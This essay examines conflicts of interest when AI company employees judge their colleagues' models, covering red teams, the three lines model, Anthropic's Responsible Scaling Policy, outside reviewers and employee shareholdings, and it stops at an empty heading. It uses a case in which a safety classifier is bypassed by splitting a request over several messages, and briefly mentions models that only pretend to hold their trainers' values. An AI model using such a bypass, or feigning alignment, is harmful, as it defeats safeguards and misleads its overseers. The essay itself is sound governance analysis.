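# Conflict-of-interest rules for AI company staff who judge their colleagues' models

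## Why judging a colleague's model creates a conflict of interest

Companies that build large AI models employ people to find problems in those models. Some work in a red team, which attacks the company's own system much as a hostile outsider would, to find its weaknesses before release. Others measure dangerous abilities, check whether safeguards hold, or audit the procedures behind a release decision. Job titles vary, so *internal evaluator* here means any employee in a developer's red-team, audit or safety unit who tests or judges the company's own models. The *product team* means the colleagues who built, trained or are launching the model being judged.

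Outside groups also do some of the testing. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) name three: METR, which looks for dangerous capabilities; Apollo Research, which studies deception by models; and Irregular, which tests skill at hacking. But as Schuett (2023) points out in *AGI labs need an internal audit function*, an outside audit usually examines a company at a single point in time, and companies may withhold sensitive information from outsiders. Much of the routine judging therefore falls to employees, who are assessing the work of people they see every day.

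### A failure claim, from report to decision

A *failure claim* is a report, from inside or outside the company, that a model or safeguard did something it should not have done or lacks a protection it supposedly has.

A company plans to release a model in nine days. The model comes with a classifier, a smaller program that reads each request and blocks those for help with malicious software. An outside researcher reports that she can get past the classifier by splitting her request over several messages.

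When someone reports a way around a model's safety classifier, an employee, perhaps a security engineer working through a shared inbox, first reads the report. The engineer decides whether it is a failure claim, a duplicate, or a misunderstanding of what the classifier is for. If the report passes this check, an internal evaluator tries to reproduce the failure, and this takes judgment. A language model may answer the same request differently each time, so the evaluator has to choose how many attempts to make, on which version of the model, and how useful an answer must be before it counts as harmful. If the method works in four attempts out of sixty, there may be no set standard for deciding whether that is a failure.

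The evaluator, or someone more senior, then rates the severity based on how much damage could follow, how many people could carry out the trick, and whether a web search would give them the same help. In this company, the evaluator can only recommend delaying the launch. A vice-president who is also responsible for the release date has the power to order a delay. Another company might give that power to a safety committee or the board.

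Every step needs judgement, and the early steps are the hardest for others to see. When a vice-president overrules a severe rating, there is a record and probably an argument. But if an evaluator gives up after ten attempts and closes the ticket as "could not reproduce", the vice-president never hears about the problem.

Now suppose that the evaluator who picked up this claim spent last winter building the classifier.

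### Conflict, bias and appearance

A conflict of interest does not show that an employee will judge a colleague's model badly. The employee may be very scrupulous. The concept is useful because it lets a company act without first determining whether the employee will judge well.

Medicine has worked out the idea of a conflict of interest in some detail, because doctors and researchers often have ties to the firms whose products they assess. *Conflict of Interest in Medical Research, Education, and Practice* (Institute of Medicine, 2009) defines a conflict of interest as a set of circumstances that creates a risk that a secondary interest will unduly influence a professional's judgement about a primary one. The primary interest is whatever the job exists to serve, which is the patient's welfare for a doctor and presumably a true account of what the model does for an internal evaluator. Secondary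 interests include money, professional advancement, recognition, and the wish to do favours for friends and colleagues. Most of these are respectable, but they do harm when they outweigh the primary interest in a decision.

The committee still concentrated on money, because money is easier to measure and so easier to regulate fairly. That emphasis fits the evaluator less well. His stake in a particular claim is a winter's work, some reputation, and the goodwill of people whose help he will need next week, and there may be no payment involved. The definition also covers stakes that push the other way. An evaluator who made his name by finding dramatic failures, or who lost an argument with the product team in the spring, has a reason to rate a claim too high.

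A conflict of interest exists as soon as the classifier's builder takes on the claim, even if he goes on to rate it perfectly, whereas bias means that the interest did affect his judgement. The second chapter of the National Academies' report, *Principles for Identifying and Assessing Conflicts of Interest*, explains why rules should look at circumstances rather than motives. Outsiders can rarely establish a motive, and a serious attempt to do so would be slow and intrusive. An interest may also influence people without their noticing. The committee rejected the alternative of judging the decision itself and ignoring the interests behind it, because most of the people who bear the consequences cannot assess the decision, and those who can may manage it only after the damage is done. It added that many decisions are close calls, with plausible reasons on several sides, as with the four successes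 in sixty.

Authorities disagree about whether conflict-of-interest rules should cover the appearance of bias. The committee disliked rules that tell professionals to avoid even the appearance of a conflict. It argued that every conflict is already a matter of how things look to people who cannot see motives. In its view, a rule that distinguishes "actual" from "perceived" conflicts implies that a conflict becomes real only when somebody gives in to it, which is already misconduct. It also thought that vague references to appearances let uninformed suspicion taint proper behaviour. The Institute of Internal Auditors, which sets standards for people who check a company's controls from within, takes a broader view. Its *Global Internal Audit Standards* (2024) define conflicts of interest to include situations that may only "appear to influence" an auditor's judgement.

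The difference is smaller than it looks, since the committee also wanted its rules to protect public confidence. Its definition still seems better for an AI company. In a firm where most people have worked with most others, nearly everyone looks compromised to somebody, so a rule that counted every suspicion would leave nobody to do the judging. *Conflict of interest* will therefore mean a stake or relationship that could sway a judgement, whether or not it does.

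Conflicts also vary in severity, which the committee judges by the likelihood of undue influence and the seriousness of the possible harm. Undue influence is more likely when the person has a larger stake, a longer or closer relationship, or more freedom in deciding. The seriousness of the harm depends on what is at stake, how many people the decision affects, and whether anyone independent checks it. The classifier's builder has a severe conflict by almost all of these measures, because he has months invested and wide discretion, the model will have many users, and nobody reopens closed tickets.

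A conflict of interest can come from a *particular tie*, which some evaluators have and others lack, or from a *company-wide interest*, which all employees have, such as owning company stock. Giving the evaluation to a colleague may remove a particular tie, but it can't remove a company-wide interest.

### Independent units and objective people

The IIA's standards distinguish independence from objectivity, though discussions of in-house testing often treat the two as synonyms. Independence is the audit function's freedom from conditions that could stop it from doing its work without bias. Objectivity is the individual auditor's "unbiased mental attitude".

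A safety unit can be independent while one of its evaluators has a conflict of interest, and the reverse is also possible. The unit might report directly to the board, with a budget that no product manager controls, and still ask the person who wrote a classifier to evaluate a claim about it. Or an evaluator with no tie to a model might work under the vice-president who wants it released soon. Replacing the evaluator solves the first problem but not the second, because the replacement would have the same boss.

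### The three lines

Many industries divide up the work of checking using the three lines model. It began in 2013 as the "three lines of defense", and the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) revised it in 2020 and again in a statement of 8 July 2026.

The first line is the people who deliver the product and own its risks, which in an AI company means the product team. The second line is specialists who help manage those risks by advising, monitoring, and challenging the first line. The third line is internal audit, which answers to the board, makes no management decisions, and reports on whether the other two are doing their work properly. Schuett had already applied the scheme to AI companies in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2022), where he argued that it could expose gaps in a company's risk coverage and help the board oversee management.

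A red team usually belongs in the second line. This is an inference, because the IIA wrote for organisations of every kind and not AI developers in particular, but it is a fairly safe one. In the version of its model that preceded the 2026 statement, the IIA listed testing, analysing and reporting on risk among second-line roles, and a red team does all three. The IIA also wrote there that because second-line work feeds into management's own decisions, the people who do it are "never fully independent from management, regardless of reporting lines and accountabilities". A direct line to the board, which the IIA notes the law requires in some regulated financial institutions, gives them some distance from management but does not make them internal auditors.

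The lines describe roles, and the IIA allows one person to hold roles in both the first and second. Building the classifier was first-line work, so if its builder joined the red team in spring and still fixes the classifier when it breaks, he holds both roles at once. The IIA is stricter about internal audit, which should decline to give assurance on any activity it is, or recently was, responsible for. The text does not put the same duty on the second line.

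According to Schuett (2023), employees who look for ways to misuse an unreleased model and report to the research lead are doing an audit internally, but they are not internal audit in the technical sense. The research lead may gain from the launch and may play down the risks to the board, whose members often work part-time and depend on executives' reports. An internal audit team would tell the board how far to trust those reports. Schuett found no public sign of such a team at OpenAI, Google DeepMind or Anthropic at the time. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues still saw little evidence that any assurance at AI developers covered company-wide governance or compliance with the developers' own safety frameworks.

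Even a good internal audit team would probably not take over the classifier claim. Internal auditors usually check whether the process is sound, and a single ticket is too small for them. Gomez and colleagues describe audits of the model itself, including whether classifiers reliably block harmful outputs, but they rate these as the most expensive kind and the fastest to go out of date, since new ways around a safeguard keep appearing. Most individual claims will stay with the second line, close to the people who built the system.

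The boundaries between the lines have recently become less clear. Norman Marks, a writer on risk and audit, complains in *Is Risk Management a 2nd Line Function* that the 2026 wording defines the second line so broadly that it is hard to say who falls outside it. As he reads it, information security belongs to both the first and second lines. Mims (2026), in *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model*, reads the new statement as still expecting second-line staff to keep enough organisational separation to spot emerging risks. Even in internal audit, roles are mixed in practice, with roughly 32% of leaders reporting at least some second-line involvement in the IIA's *New Research Highlights Increased Synergy Between Internal Audit and Risk Management*.

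### The people who know the model best

Keeping the classifier's builder away from the claim would remove the conflict of interest, but he is probably the best person to investigate it. He will guess at once why split messages get through and which variations to try next. A colleague who has never seen the code may need days, with nine left before launch, and may write "could not reproduce" in good faith because she tried the wrong variations. The builder's knowledge and his stake both come from the winter he spent on the classifier, so a rule that excludes him because of his stake also excludes his knowledge.

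Medicine has faced this problem. The committee described a scientist who holds the patent on a promising discovery. It accepted that a medical centre might let him help develop the product and design an early trial, because safe use could depend on his knowledge. The expected benefit would have to exceed the risk, safeguards would have to reduce the risk to an acceptable level, and such cases should be exceptional.

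The last condition is awkward for an AI developer. If the only four or five people who understand a safeguard well are the ones who made it, the exception becomes the norm. Gomez and colleagues describe model audits as dependent on scarce specialists, and cite an estimate that major releases arrive roughly every 110 days, which leaves little time to train someone new. Bringing in an outsider also raises the risk of a leak, because a useful check requires giving that person access.

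A company that takes the conflict seriously must decide which ties are strong enough for *disqualification*, the removal of an evaluator from a case. (Evaluators who step aside unasked *recuse* themselves.) This includes setting a *look-back period*, the time after leaving a piece of work during which a person may not judge it.

The company must also choose between two kinds of rule. An *automatic rule* removes any evaluator with a listed tie, whatever the circumstances. Under a *case-by-case rule*, somebody weighs the tie, the claim and the alternatives before deciding. The company must also decide who replaces a removed evaluator, and how much standing separation to build between evaluators and product teams in reporting line, pay, information or duties. Such a separation is called a *firewall*, and people disagree about whether any in-house unit can be independent enough even behind a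 good one.

These choices constrain each other. If only three people at a company understand a classifier, and all three helped build it, the company cannot automatically bar builders from judging it until it finds or trains someone else who understands it.

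## What company policies and laws now require

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has set out in some detail which outsiders may judge its work, but it has published almost nothing about which of its employees may do so. This difference appears in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks. Version 3.4 of the policy took effect on 8 July 2026.

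The framework binds only Anthropic, so its gaps are not evidence of how OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft or Meta choose the people who judge their models. They are weak evidence even of Anthropic's own practice, since the company may have unpublished staff rules or good informal habits. But where the framework has a gap, an employee with a complaint has no published rule to cite.

### Who decides at Anthropic

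Anthropic's policy centers on the Risk Report, a public account of how dangerous the company's models are and whether their benefits justify the danger. Anthropic commits to publishing one every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly released models and some internal ones, including any the company uses for large-scale autonomous research.

Anthropic's own subject matter experts assess the risks and draft a report. Colleagues then comment on the draft, looking for weak methods, gaps in the analysis and missing evidence, and Anthropic usually asks some trusted outsiders to comment too. The draft and the comments go to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the staff member who carries out the policy. These two make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate and on any development or deployment plans that follow from it. They then send their decision,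 the report and the internal feedback to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that shares in the oversight.

This procedure does not limit who the experts may be. Someone who built a safeguard may assess it, draft the passage on how well it works, and comment on the draft. For staff, including the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the policy has no list of disqualifying ties, no look-back period, and no duty to declare an interest or step aside.

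Suppose the builder of the classifier, with his ticket and nine days to launch, worked under this policy. If he closed the ticket, he would probably do so between two Risk Reports, and no reader would hear of it. Anthropic has published a plan to keep classifiers at least as robust as its first generation on models that could help people with basic training make chemical or biological weapons. If his classifier guarded against that kind of help, closing the ticket could matter a good deal, because it would bear directly on that plan. Each Risk Report must also discuss how effective the safeguards are, and the experts who write that passage presumably rely on records made by the people closest to the safeguards.

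Company leaders also have considerable discretion. In February, Anthropic (2026) announced on its policy updates page that it had determined Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross a threshold for automating AI research. It added that confidently ruling out the threshold was becoming harder and required assessments that were "more subjective than we would like". According to the Institute of Medicine, wide discretion is one factor that makes a conflict of interest more severe, and here the people exercising it run the company whose model is awaiting a decision.

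A company may argue that its own model adds little danger because rivals' models already pose the same danger, which Anthropic calls marginal risk analysis. When this argument plays a major role in a decision to go ahead, Anthropic's policy requires its board and trust to explicitly approve the Risk Report. The policy does not specify who judges whether the role was major.

Wide readership is the other main check on the insiders. At least 200 employees receive the final report unredacted, and all staff with regular clearance receive a minimally redacted version. Until July, everyone with regular clearance received the full version. Anthropic attributed the change to the sensitivity of some material and the company's growth. Readers may well catch a bad argument in the report, but they are much less likely to notice a ticket it leaves out. If they hold shares, they also have the same company-wide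 interest as the people who wrote it.

The policy does address sabotage and misuse by insiders. Its recommendations for the whole industry include controls to stop employees, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting round the rules on how they may use the most capable models. Anthropic also plans to use AI to search its development logs for concerning behaviour by insiders, whether people or AI systems. These measures would not address the bias of a conscientious engineer who judges his own classifier too favourably.

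### What an outside reviewer may not have

Outsiders face stricter conditions when they formally review a Risk Report. The reviewing organisation may hold no financial interest in Anthropic. The individual reviewers, and everyone above them in their reporting chain, may have neither a financial interest in the company nor a close personal relationship with anyone who works there, which the policy defines as family, romance or a shared home. These conditions apply automatically, regardless of how many shares a reviewer holds or how often she sees a relative.

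Other conditions need judgement. Reviewers must have significant experience of testing for dangerous abilities, and should understand how such tests can mislead, for example when a model only pretends to hold the values its trainers want. They must also have incentives to be candid. Anthropic says, for example, that teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend entirely on it and similar companies should not be reviewers. The company consults its board on the choice of reviewers and needs the trust's approval. The trust gained this power in version 3.2, in April 2026.

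The named ties leave out past work on the safeguard under review. An engineer who built a safeguard at Anthropic, left last month and sold her shares could join a reviewing organisation and pass every test on the list, because the policy has no look-back period for outsiders either. Anthropic could still turn her down, since the listed ties are only a minimum, and so could the trust, but someone would have to notice her past work and consider it a conflict of interest.

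These conditions would be hard to copy into a rule for staff. A ban on financial interests would exclude every employee who owns shares, including the chief executive. The ban on close personal relationships would transfer more easily, since a company can usually find an evaluator who has no such relationship with the head of the product team. The clause about the reporting chain is awkward because it makes sense only if a superior's stake can influence the reviewer, and an employee's reporting chain at Anthropic ends with the chief executive, who also makes the final determination. The company could reasonably answer that outside review exists to provide a check that doesn't depend on insiders being disinterested. The strength of that answer depends on when the outside reviewers become involved and what they can do.

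Anthropic sends outside reviewers the report within a week of submitting it to the board and the trust, after the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have approved it. The reviewers have 30 days to comment. Their public commentary covers whether the report holds enough information, how strong its reasoning is, where they disagree, and whether the redactions are reasonable. They cannot overturn the decision. Anthropic has said it will try to work towards finishing the outside review before the board and the trust do theirs, and may later require that order.

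Outsiders who comment informally on a draft before approval do so early enough to influence it. The policy requires only that they be trusted and have relevant expertise. The conflict rules for formal reviewers don't cover them.

The policy doesn't define "financial interest", and the meaning matters for evaluators such as METR. According to Chan and Huamani, in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, an Associated Press report of November 2026, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its work, but AI companies have given it access to their models and free usage, which it also uses for its own research and engineering. On a narrow reading, METR has no financial interest, because it gains nothing when Anthropic's value rises. On a broader reading it does, because free usage is worth money and a company can stop supplying it. The narrow reading seems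 more natural, because the policy deals with dependence in its separate condition about candour. That condition is easy to meet, since it excludes only reviewers who depend "entirely" on such companies.

In October 2026 Anthropic described a closer arrangement, in which outside evaluators work inside the company with access much like an employee's. *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also requires these evaluators to be independent, starting with holding no equity in Anthropic. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR's team inside the company does not share its work with METR colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. The Responsible Scaling Policy does not set up this kind of firewall for Anthropic's own evaluators.

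### When outside review becomes compulsory

Anthropic describes outside review as an experiment and a practice it is working towards. Review is compulsory when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and is "significantly redacted". The trust can also ask for a review of all or part of a report at any time.

A report is significantly redacted if the public version leaves out so much that a reader could not meaningfully assess whether to agree with its conclusions. The Responsible Scaling Officer, the chief executive, the board or the trust can make that finding, and the wording suggests that any one of them is enough. This is sensible because a single reluctant executive cannot block the review.

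The company's own interests could more easily influence the other half of the trigger. A model is highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it crosses the threshold for automated AI research. It crosses that threshold if the company's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost (within a factor of five), or if the company observes or expects AI progress at double the earlier rate, where automation plausibly accounts for much of the increase and the trend looks likely to speed up further. Honest judges could reasonably disagree about how to apply "expect" and "plausibly". Anthropic admits in the policy's changelog that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", and in July 2026 it revised the definition again. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose such revisions and the board approves them in consultation with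 the trust, so the people whose judgement the outsiders would review help decide when the review is due.

On 5 November 2026 METR published an outside assessment of one part of the August Risk Report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that catastrophic risks from the models in question had been low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed what it called their "early warning threshold". On 9 November Anthropic published a safety document for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it did not consider that model to have met the threshold for AI-assisted research, though it called the assessment uncertain. The next day Anthropic told American securities regulators that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that the company based this on what it expects from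 future models and on its overall rate of progress.

Zinner sees no contradiction, since one document concerns a single model and the other the direction of the company's research. But the difference may determine whether outside review is required, because the requirement depends on a report covering a model that crosses the threshold. On a literal reading, a finding about future models does not trigger it, and the company could keep issuing heavily redacted reports without a formal review until it concludes that a particular model qualifies. This is an inference from the wording, and Anthropic may interpret its own policy more broadly.

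None of this shows that the insiders judged badly in August. METR's staff also disagreed and were uncertain about how fast Anthropic was speeding up, as Chan and Huamani note, and careful people could have reached either conclusion. The case does show that a conflict of interest can operate at this point without anyone noticing. That same month, the company was preparing to sell shares to the public, possibly in the largest sale ever, and investors would read a finding on the threshold.

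METR's review was also narrower than the full review described in the policy, because METR evaluated only one section. Anthropic may divide a full review among several outsiders, as long as at least one of them evaluates each section. METR says that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's post, and that METR could disclose whether Anthropic had done so and whether important findings depended on the redacted material.

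### Complaints about the judges

Under Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, an employee who thinks a colleague has judged a model dishonestly or skipped a required step can file a noncompliance report, anonymously or by name. The employee can choose who receives it, and the options include the Responsible Scaling Officer and at least one executive who does not report to that officer. Anthropic commits to investigate promptly, document its findings, protect the reporter from retaliation, and update the board every quarter. If it substantiates a report that involves a material safety risk, it must notify the board promptly.

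Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer approves development and deployment decisions, oversees the policy's implementation, interprets unclear wording in it, and receives reports of violations. A complaint about a deployment decision could therefore go to the person who approved it. To address this, Anthropic requires that at least one board member receive any report about the officer's own conduct.

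This clause is the closest the policy comes to a conflict-of-interest rule for staff. It ensures that a director hears about the complaint, but it doesn't require the officer to withdraw. The policy doesn't say who investigates these complaints or any others. It has no equivalent clause for complaints about other executives who receive reports, though the employee can choose another recipient.

Anthropic also has a separate policy on noncompliance reporting and retaliation. It released an updated version internally in February 2026 and published it in March, saying it had added reporting channels and a way for employees to ask informally about possible violations. AIWI, a group that comments on whistleblowing at AI companies, notes in its review that the policy covers only suspected breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic handles other misconduct under policies that were not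 public when AIWI wrote. AIWI also reads the policy as open to research partners and evaluation organisations, so outside testers could apparently use it.

A failure claim is usually different. The outside researcher who splits her request over several messages is claiming that a filter doesn't work, not that anyone broke a policy. Anthropic's *voluntary commitments* list several ways to report such a problem: a public form for security vulnerabilities, bug bounty programmes that pay for flaws, including flaws in the classifiers, an email address for safety problems, and informal contact with researchers. These routes determine where a claim arrives, but the Responsible Scaling Policy has no rule on which employee then decides whether it is real, or on whether that employee may have built the filter.

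The company's plans may give that employee a further interest in the answer. Once its models can automate research, Anthropic wants its internal red team to be better at finding ways past its safeguards than all the participants in its bounty programmes combined. Anyone who both works towards that goal and rules on bounty claims would have a reason to undervalue outsiders' findings, because each rejected claim makes the red team look better by comparison. The policy doesn't specify whether the same people do both jobs.

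Anthropic has already judged its own compliance in public, in an October 2024 review of its policy's first year that reported four shortfalls. It had finished one set of tests three days late. It had also changed some test tasks without updating the policy, which an ambiguous clause might have forbidden. Its tests in one area weren't designed to establish the required safety margin. In some tests, it had left out basic methods for drawing out a model's abilities, such as taking the best of several attempts or having the model reason step by step. Anthropic concluded that the shortfalls posed minimal risk.

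The omitted methods are the most serious of the four shortfalls, because a test without them will tend to make a model look weaker than it is. The company thought the risk of a large underestimate was low, and it may have been right. It also deserves credit for publishing the list voluntarily. But the company had an interest in the result, and it decided both what counted as a shortfall and how much each one mattered.

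Since then, Anthropic has added a roughly annual third-party review of whether it followed the policy's main procedures. The review does not cover the substance of its decisions. The section that sets up the review contains no conflict rules for the reviewer. The bans on financial interests and close relationships are written for reviewers of Risk Reports, and the policy leaves open whether they also apply to this reviewer. Anthropic also commits to regular internal reviews of how it implements the policy, but does not specify who carries them out.

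### The law and the White House accord

A company's framework is separate from its legal duties, although each has shaped the other. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the European Union's AI Act. Anthropic warns that its Responsible Scaling Policy isn't designed to cover every regulatory requirement, and it addresses differing requirements under laws such as SB 53 in a separate compliance document. The policy therefore can't establish what any of these laws require of the people who judge a model.

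*Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, published on thezvi, includes a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company. Calvin calls its separate "frontier compliance framework" weaker than the Responsible Scaling Policy and says it has no binding provisions on models that the company uses only internally. If he is right, the framework would not help an employee who assesses a model before its internal use, whatever ties that employee had. This is one critic's reading, made during an argument about the company's sincerity.

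In September 2026 Anthropic signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement between the American government and leading AI companies. Anthropic says the signatories pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. As Anthropic describes it, the pledge would still allow a company to let a classifier's builder rule on a claim against the classifier, as long as the company also worked with an independent evaluator.

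Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants legislation to go further. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives an early outline with five elements: risk assessment requirements, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, limits on the speed at which AI can improve itself, and a managed pace for the whole frontier. The outline again relies mostly on outside evaluators. Their independence is easier to require by law, since a legislature can ban auditors from owning shares in the companies they audit but can hardly require employees to have no interest in their employer.

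The provisions differ in whom they cover and in what they demand of those people:

| Provision | Whom it covers | Rule on conflicts of interest |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Policy: drafting and approving Risk Reports | The company's own staff and executives | None |
| Responsible Scaling Policy: informal comments on drafts | Both | None |
| Responsible Scaling Policy: formal review of Risk Reports | Outsiders | No financial interest, family tie, romantic tie or shared home; incentives to be candid; the trust approves the choice |
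| Responsible Scaling Policy: yearly check on procedure | Outsiders | None stated for this check |
| Responsible Scaling Policy: noncompliance reports | The company's own staff | A board member must be among the recipients if the report concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer; no rule on who investigates |
| Anthropic's conditions for independent evaluators | Outsiders | No equity in the company, among other conditions |
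| White House accord, as Anthropic describes it | Outsiders | Auditors or evaluators must be independent |

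## Listing the ties that can sway an evaluator

Anthropic's bans on financial interests and close relationships for outside reviewers leave out many ties that matter. Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, name others that can compromise an outside assessor, including reliance on one client, a bonus linked to the AI company's results, and a later job at the company assessed. An employee depends on a single client by definition, and she may also have ties that an outsider rarely has, such as having built the safeguard she is judging.

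For each tie, a company needs to know which way the tie is likely to push a judgement and how to find out about it. Some ties can be detected from the company's own records, while others are known only to the people involved.

### Ties to the work

An evaluator who *built the safeguard or the model* is more likely to distort the result through small choices while trying to reproduce a failure than by lying about it. For example, if he built a filter, he may decide that a reported trick falls outside its purpose because he knows what he meant it to catch, or he may stop after ten attempts because ten seems fair to him. He might also welcome a severe rating if he has wanted to rewrite the filter for months. Code history usually identifies builders because it records who wrote and approved each change, but it misses people who settled the design in a meeting or chose the filter's training examples.

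*Tuning* a filter can give an evaluator a narrower stake. A filter typically scores each request and blocks those above a threshold, so whoever sets the threshold decides how many harmless requests to refuse in order to stop harmful ones. Anyone who says that harmful requests get through is partly saying that this person set the threshold too high. If the company keeps a log of settings, it would show who changed the threshold and when.

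The *author of a test* has a stake when a claim implies that the test missed something. Suppose a test sends a filter 500 harmful requests, each in a single message, and the filter blocks 490. An outsider who gets through by splitting her requests across several messages shows that the 98% measures less than people thought, though she doesn't contradict it. The author may defend the test by treating split messages as a separate and lesser problem. If the filter fails the test and the product team calls the result unfair, the author has a reason to insist that the failure is real. The test's file normally names the author, though perhaps not the person who chose the pass mark.

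An evaluator who has *taken a public position*, say by telling a conference that the filter was robust, would have to correct herself publicly if she found that it wasn't. Signing an internal launch memo creates similar pressure, though fewer people would see the correction. Public statements are easy to search for, and the launch file should contain the memo. Nearly everyone who does this work has opinions about how dangerous AI is, so it seems better to count only positions on the claim being evaluated.

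### Ties to people and prospects

An evaluator's manager can influence her without saying anything if he is also responsible for the launch, because he writes her appraisal. She may soften a severe rating, or mention it to him informally and never write it down. The organisation chart shows most of these ties, but it can miss temporary assignments, and several executives may share responsibility for a large release.

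A *bonus linked to release* can cost an evaluator money if even a short delay pushes the launch past the bonus deadline. The company designed the bonus, so it can identify this tie without asking staff to disclose it. A bonus paid to a launch team is a particular tie, while a bonus paid to all staff based on annual revenue is a company-wide interest.

A *family or close personal relationship* with someone on the product team gives the evaluator a personal stake in that person's career, and perhaps in their bonus. Some of these ties are public. For example, Anthropic's chief executive and president are brother and sister (Los Angeles Times, *Anthropic's IPO caps an explosive growth period for the AI startup*, 2026). But a company may not know that two of its engineers have moved in together, and it can usually learn this only from them. Friendship can be just as strong a tie, but it is much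 harder to define.

Koivula and Tlaie compare assessors who later join a company they assessed with regulators who move to firms they once oversaw. An *expected move to the product team* is the internal version, and is easier because nobody has to resign. An evaluator who hopes to join the team in January has a reason not to delay the team's December launch. The personnel department will have any formal transfer request, but the evaluator may start hoping for the move months earlier, after a conversation over lunch. The company should therefore ask both the evaluator and the team's hiring manager about conversations as well as offers.

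*Rivalry* usually biases an evaluator against the product. It might come from an old argument, or from the evaluator's own project competing with the product team for computing power. Few people will declare a grudge, so a company would do better to ask about events, such as a failed application to join the team. Rivalry with the person making the claim biases the evaluator in the product's favour, as when an internal red team wants to look better than the outsiders in a bounty programme.

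An evaluator who owns shares in a competitor gains, if only slightly, from that competitor's success. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, still held equity in OpenAI, his previous employer, according to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested*. Coxon worked on training models, not judging them, but an evaluator could own the same shares. At a Stanford event described in NDTV's *I Like Money, Bro*, he conceded that it might be easier to argue for AI safety without the shares, and said that he liked the money. His public warnings still accused both Anthropic and OpenAI, so a financial stake is a poor guide to what a particular person will say.

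### The interest every employee shares

Reassigning a case removes the conflict of interest when an evaluator is married to the product lead, but not when the evaluator owns company shares. At a newly listed AI company, those shares can be worth far more than any bonus.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. NPR's *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026) reported that the company's 5,300 employees together held an estimated $232 billion in equity. It listed the seven co-founders' stakes separately, at more than $20 billion each.

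NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Is Just Five Years Old* (2026) derives the same total from the company's US securities filing. Employees had options to buy 1.77 billion shares at a set price. The company had promised them another 1.03 billion shares once they met conditions such as staying long enough. At the offer price of $83, the two pools come to about $232.5 billion, or $43.9 million per employee.

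*There are now more centimillionaires at Anthropic than all of L.A* (Fore, 2026) gives that average for non-founder staff only, and puts the total including the founders at roughly $433 billion at the first day's closing price of $97.17. The figures are consistent, since the employees' 2.8 billion shares would be worth about $272 billion at that price, leaving some $23 billion for each founder.

The average is still rough. It ignores the price employees must pay to exercise their options, about $2.91 a share, which would lower the average by roughly $1 million. It also counts awards that employees have not yet earned and omits shares they already own outright. International Business Times UK's *Anthropic's Potential $1.5T IPO Could Turn Early Employees Into Centi-Millionaires* (2026) notes that the filing's sale rules also cover former employees and consultants, so some of the pool may belong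 to people outside the 5,300.

An average also hides very unequal holdings. Mint's *Anthropic IPO windfall* cites estimates from Hill, a marketplace for private shares, that about 5,100 employees hold more than $1 million, 2,800 more than $10 million and nearly 600 more than $100 million. That would put the median a little over $10 million, about a quarter of the average. Reuters says in *Anthropic IPO to mint thousands of millionaires* that it could not verify Hill's figures, and the filing does not give individual holdings.

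When an evaluator joined the company probably matters more than her rank. According to an analysis by Weinberg in *Anthropic's IPO turns tech researchers into overnight millionaires*, an employee who received options on $1 million of stock in 2024 would have about $66 million of stock once the options vest, meaning she has earned the right to them. A junior evaluator who joined early may therefore stand to gain or lose more from changes in the share price than a director hired this summer.

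Owning shares probably makes evaluators more reluctant to hold up releases in general, though the effect may be too weak to notice in any one case. It is less likely to distort a judgement about one filter. A 1% fall in the price would cost the average holder about $440,000 on paper, but a single claim will rarely move the price of a company worth $1.5 trillion. Roberto Tallarita of Harvard Law School told NPR that the stock price will react if staff make safety decisions that hurt profits, and that investors will then have reasons to press the company. Dario Amodei said on the day of the listing that Anthropic would not bend to business pressure.

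Shares also give an evaluator a reason to be careful, since a serious incident after release could lower the price more than a delay would. This is a fair argument for employee ownership, but a limited one, because outsiders bear much of the harm when someone misuses a model. The share price reflects only the harm that reaches the company through lawsuits or lost customers.

Someone about to sell also has less reason to be careful. Reuters reports that non-founder staff could sell up to 10% of their holdings on the first trading day and up to 35% more after the 2026 results. An evaluator who receives a claim shortly before a sale has a more immediate interest in a quiet launch. Even an evaluator who gives shares to a cause she cares about still has a reason to want a high price, since Anthropic matches some charitable pledges three to one, according to Mint.

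Disqualifying one shareholder passes the case to another. A company can reduce the financial stake by choosing a recent recruit, but a newcomer is likely to know the safeguard least well and will usually expect shares too. To remove the interest entirely, the company has to use people who hold no equity. Stokel-Walker (2026) explains in *As Anthropic Goes Public* that Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is designed to have five "financially disinterested" trustees, who can appoint four of the company's seven directors. But the trustees oversee the company and do not rule on individual failure claims.

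A company-wide interest can reach even those who oversee the company, as it does at OpenAI. An internal group assesses a model's risks, and the chief executive, or someone he designates, decides whether to release it. A safety committee in the non-profit OpenAI Foundation can halt a release. Stokel-Walker reports that the committee's chair sits only on the foundation's board, which removes his duties to the commercial company. But the foundation owns 26% of the business, so it still gains when the company does.

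### Eight evaluators and one claim

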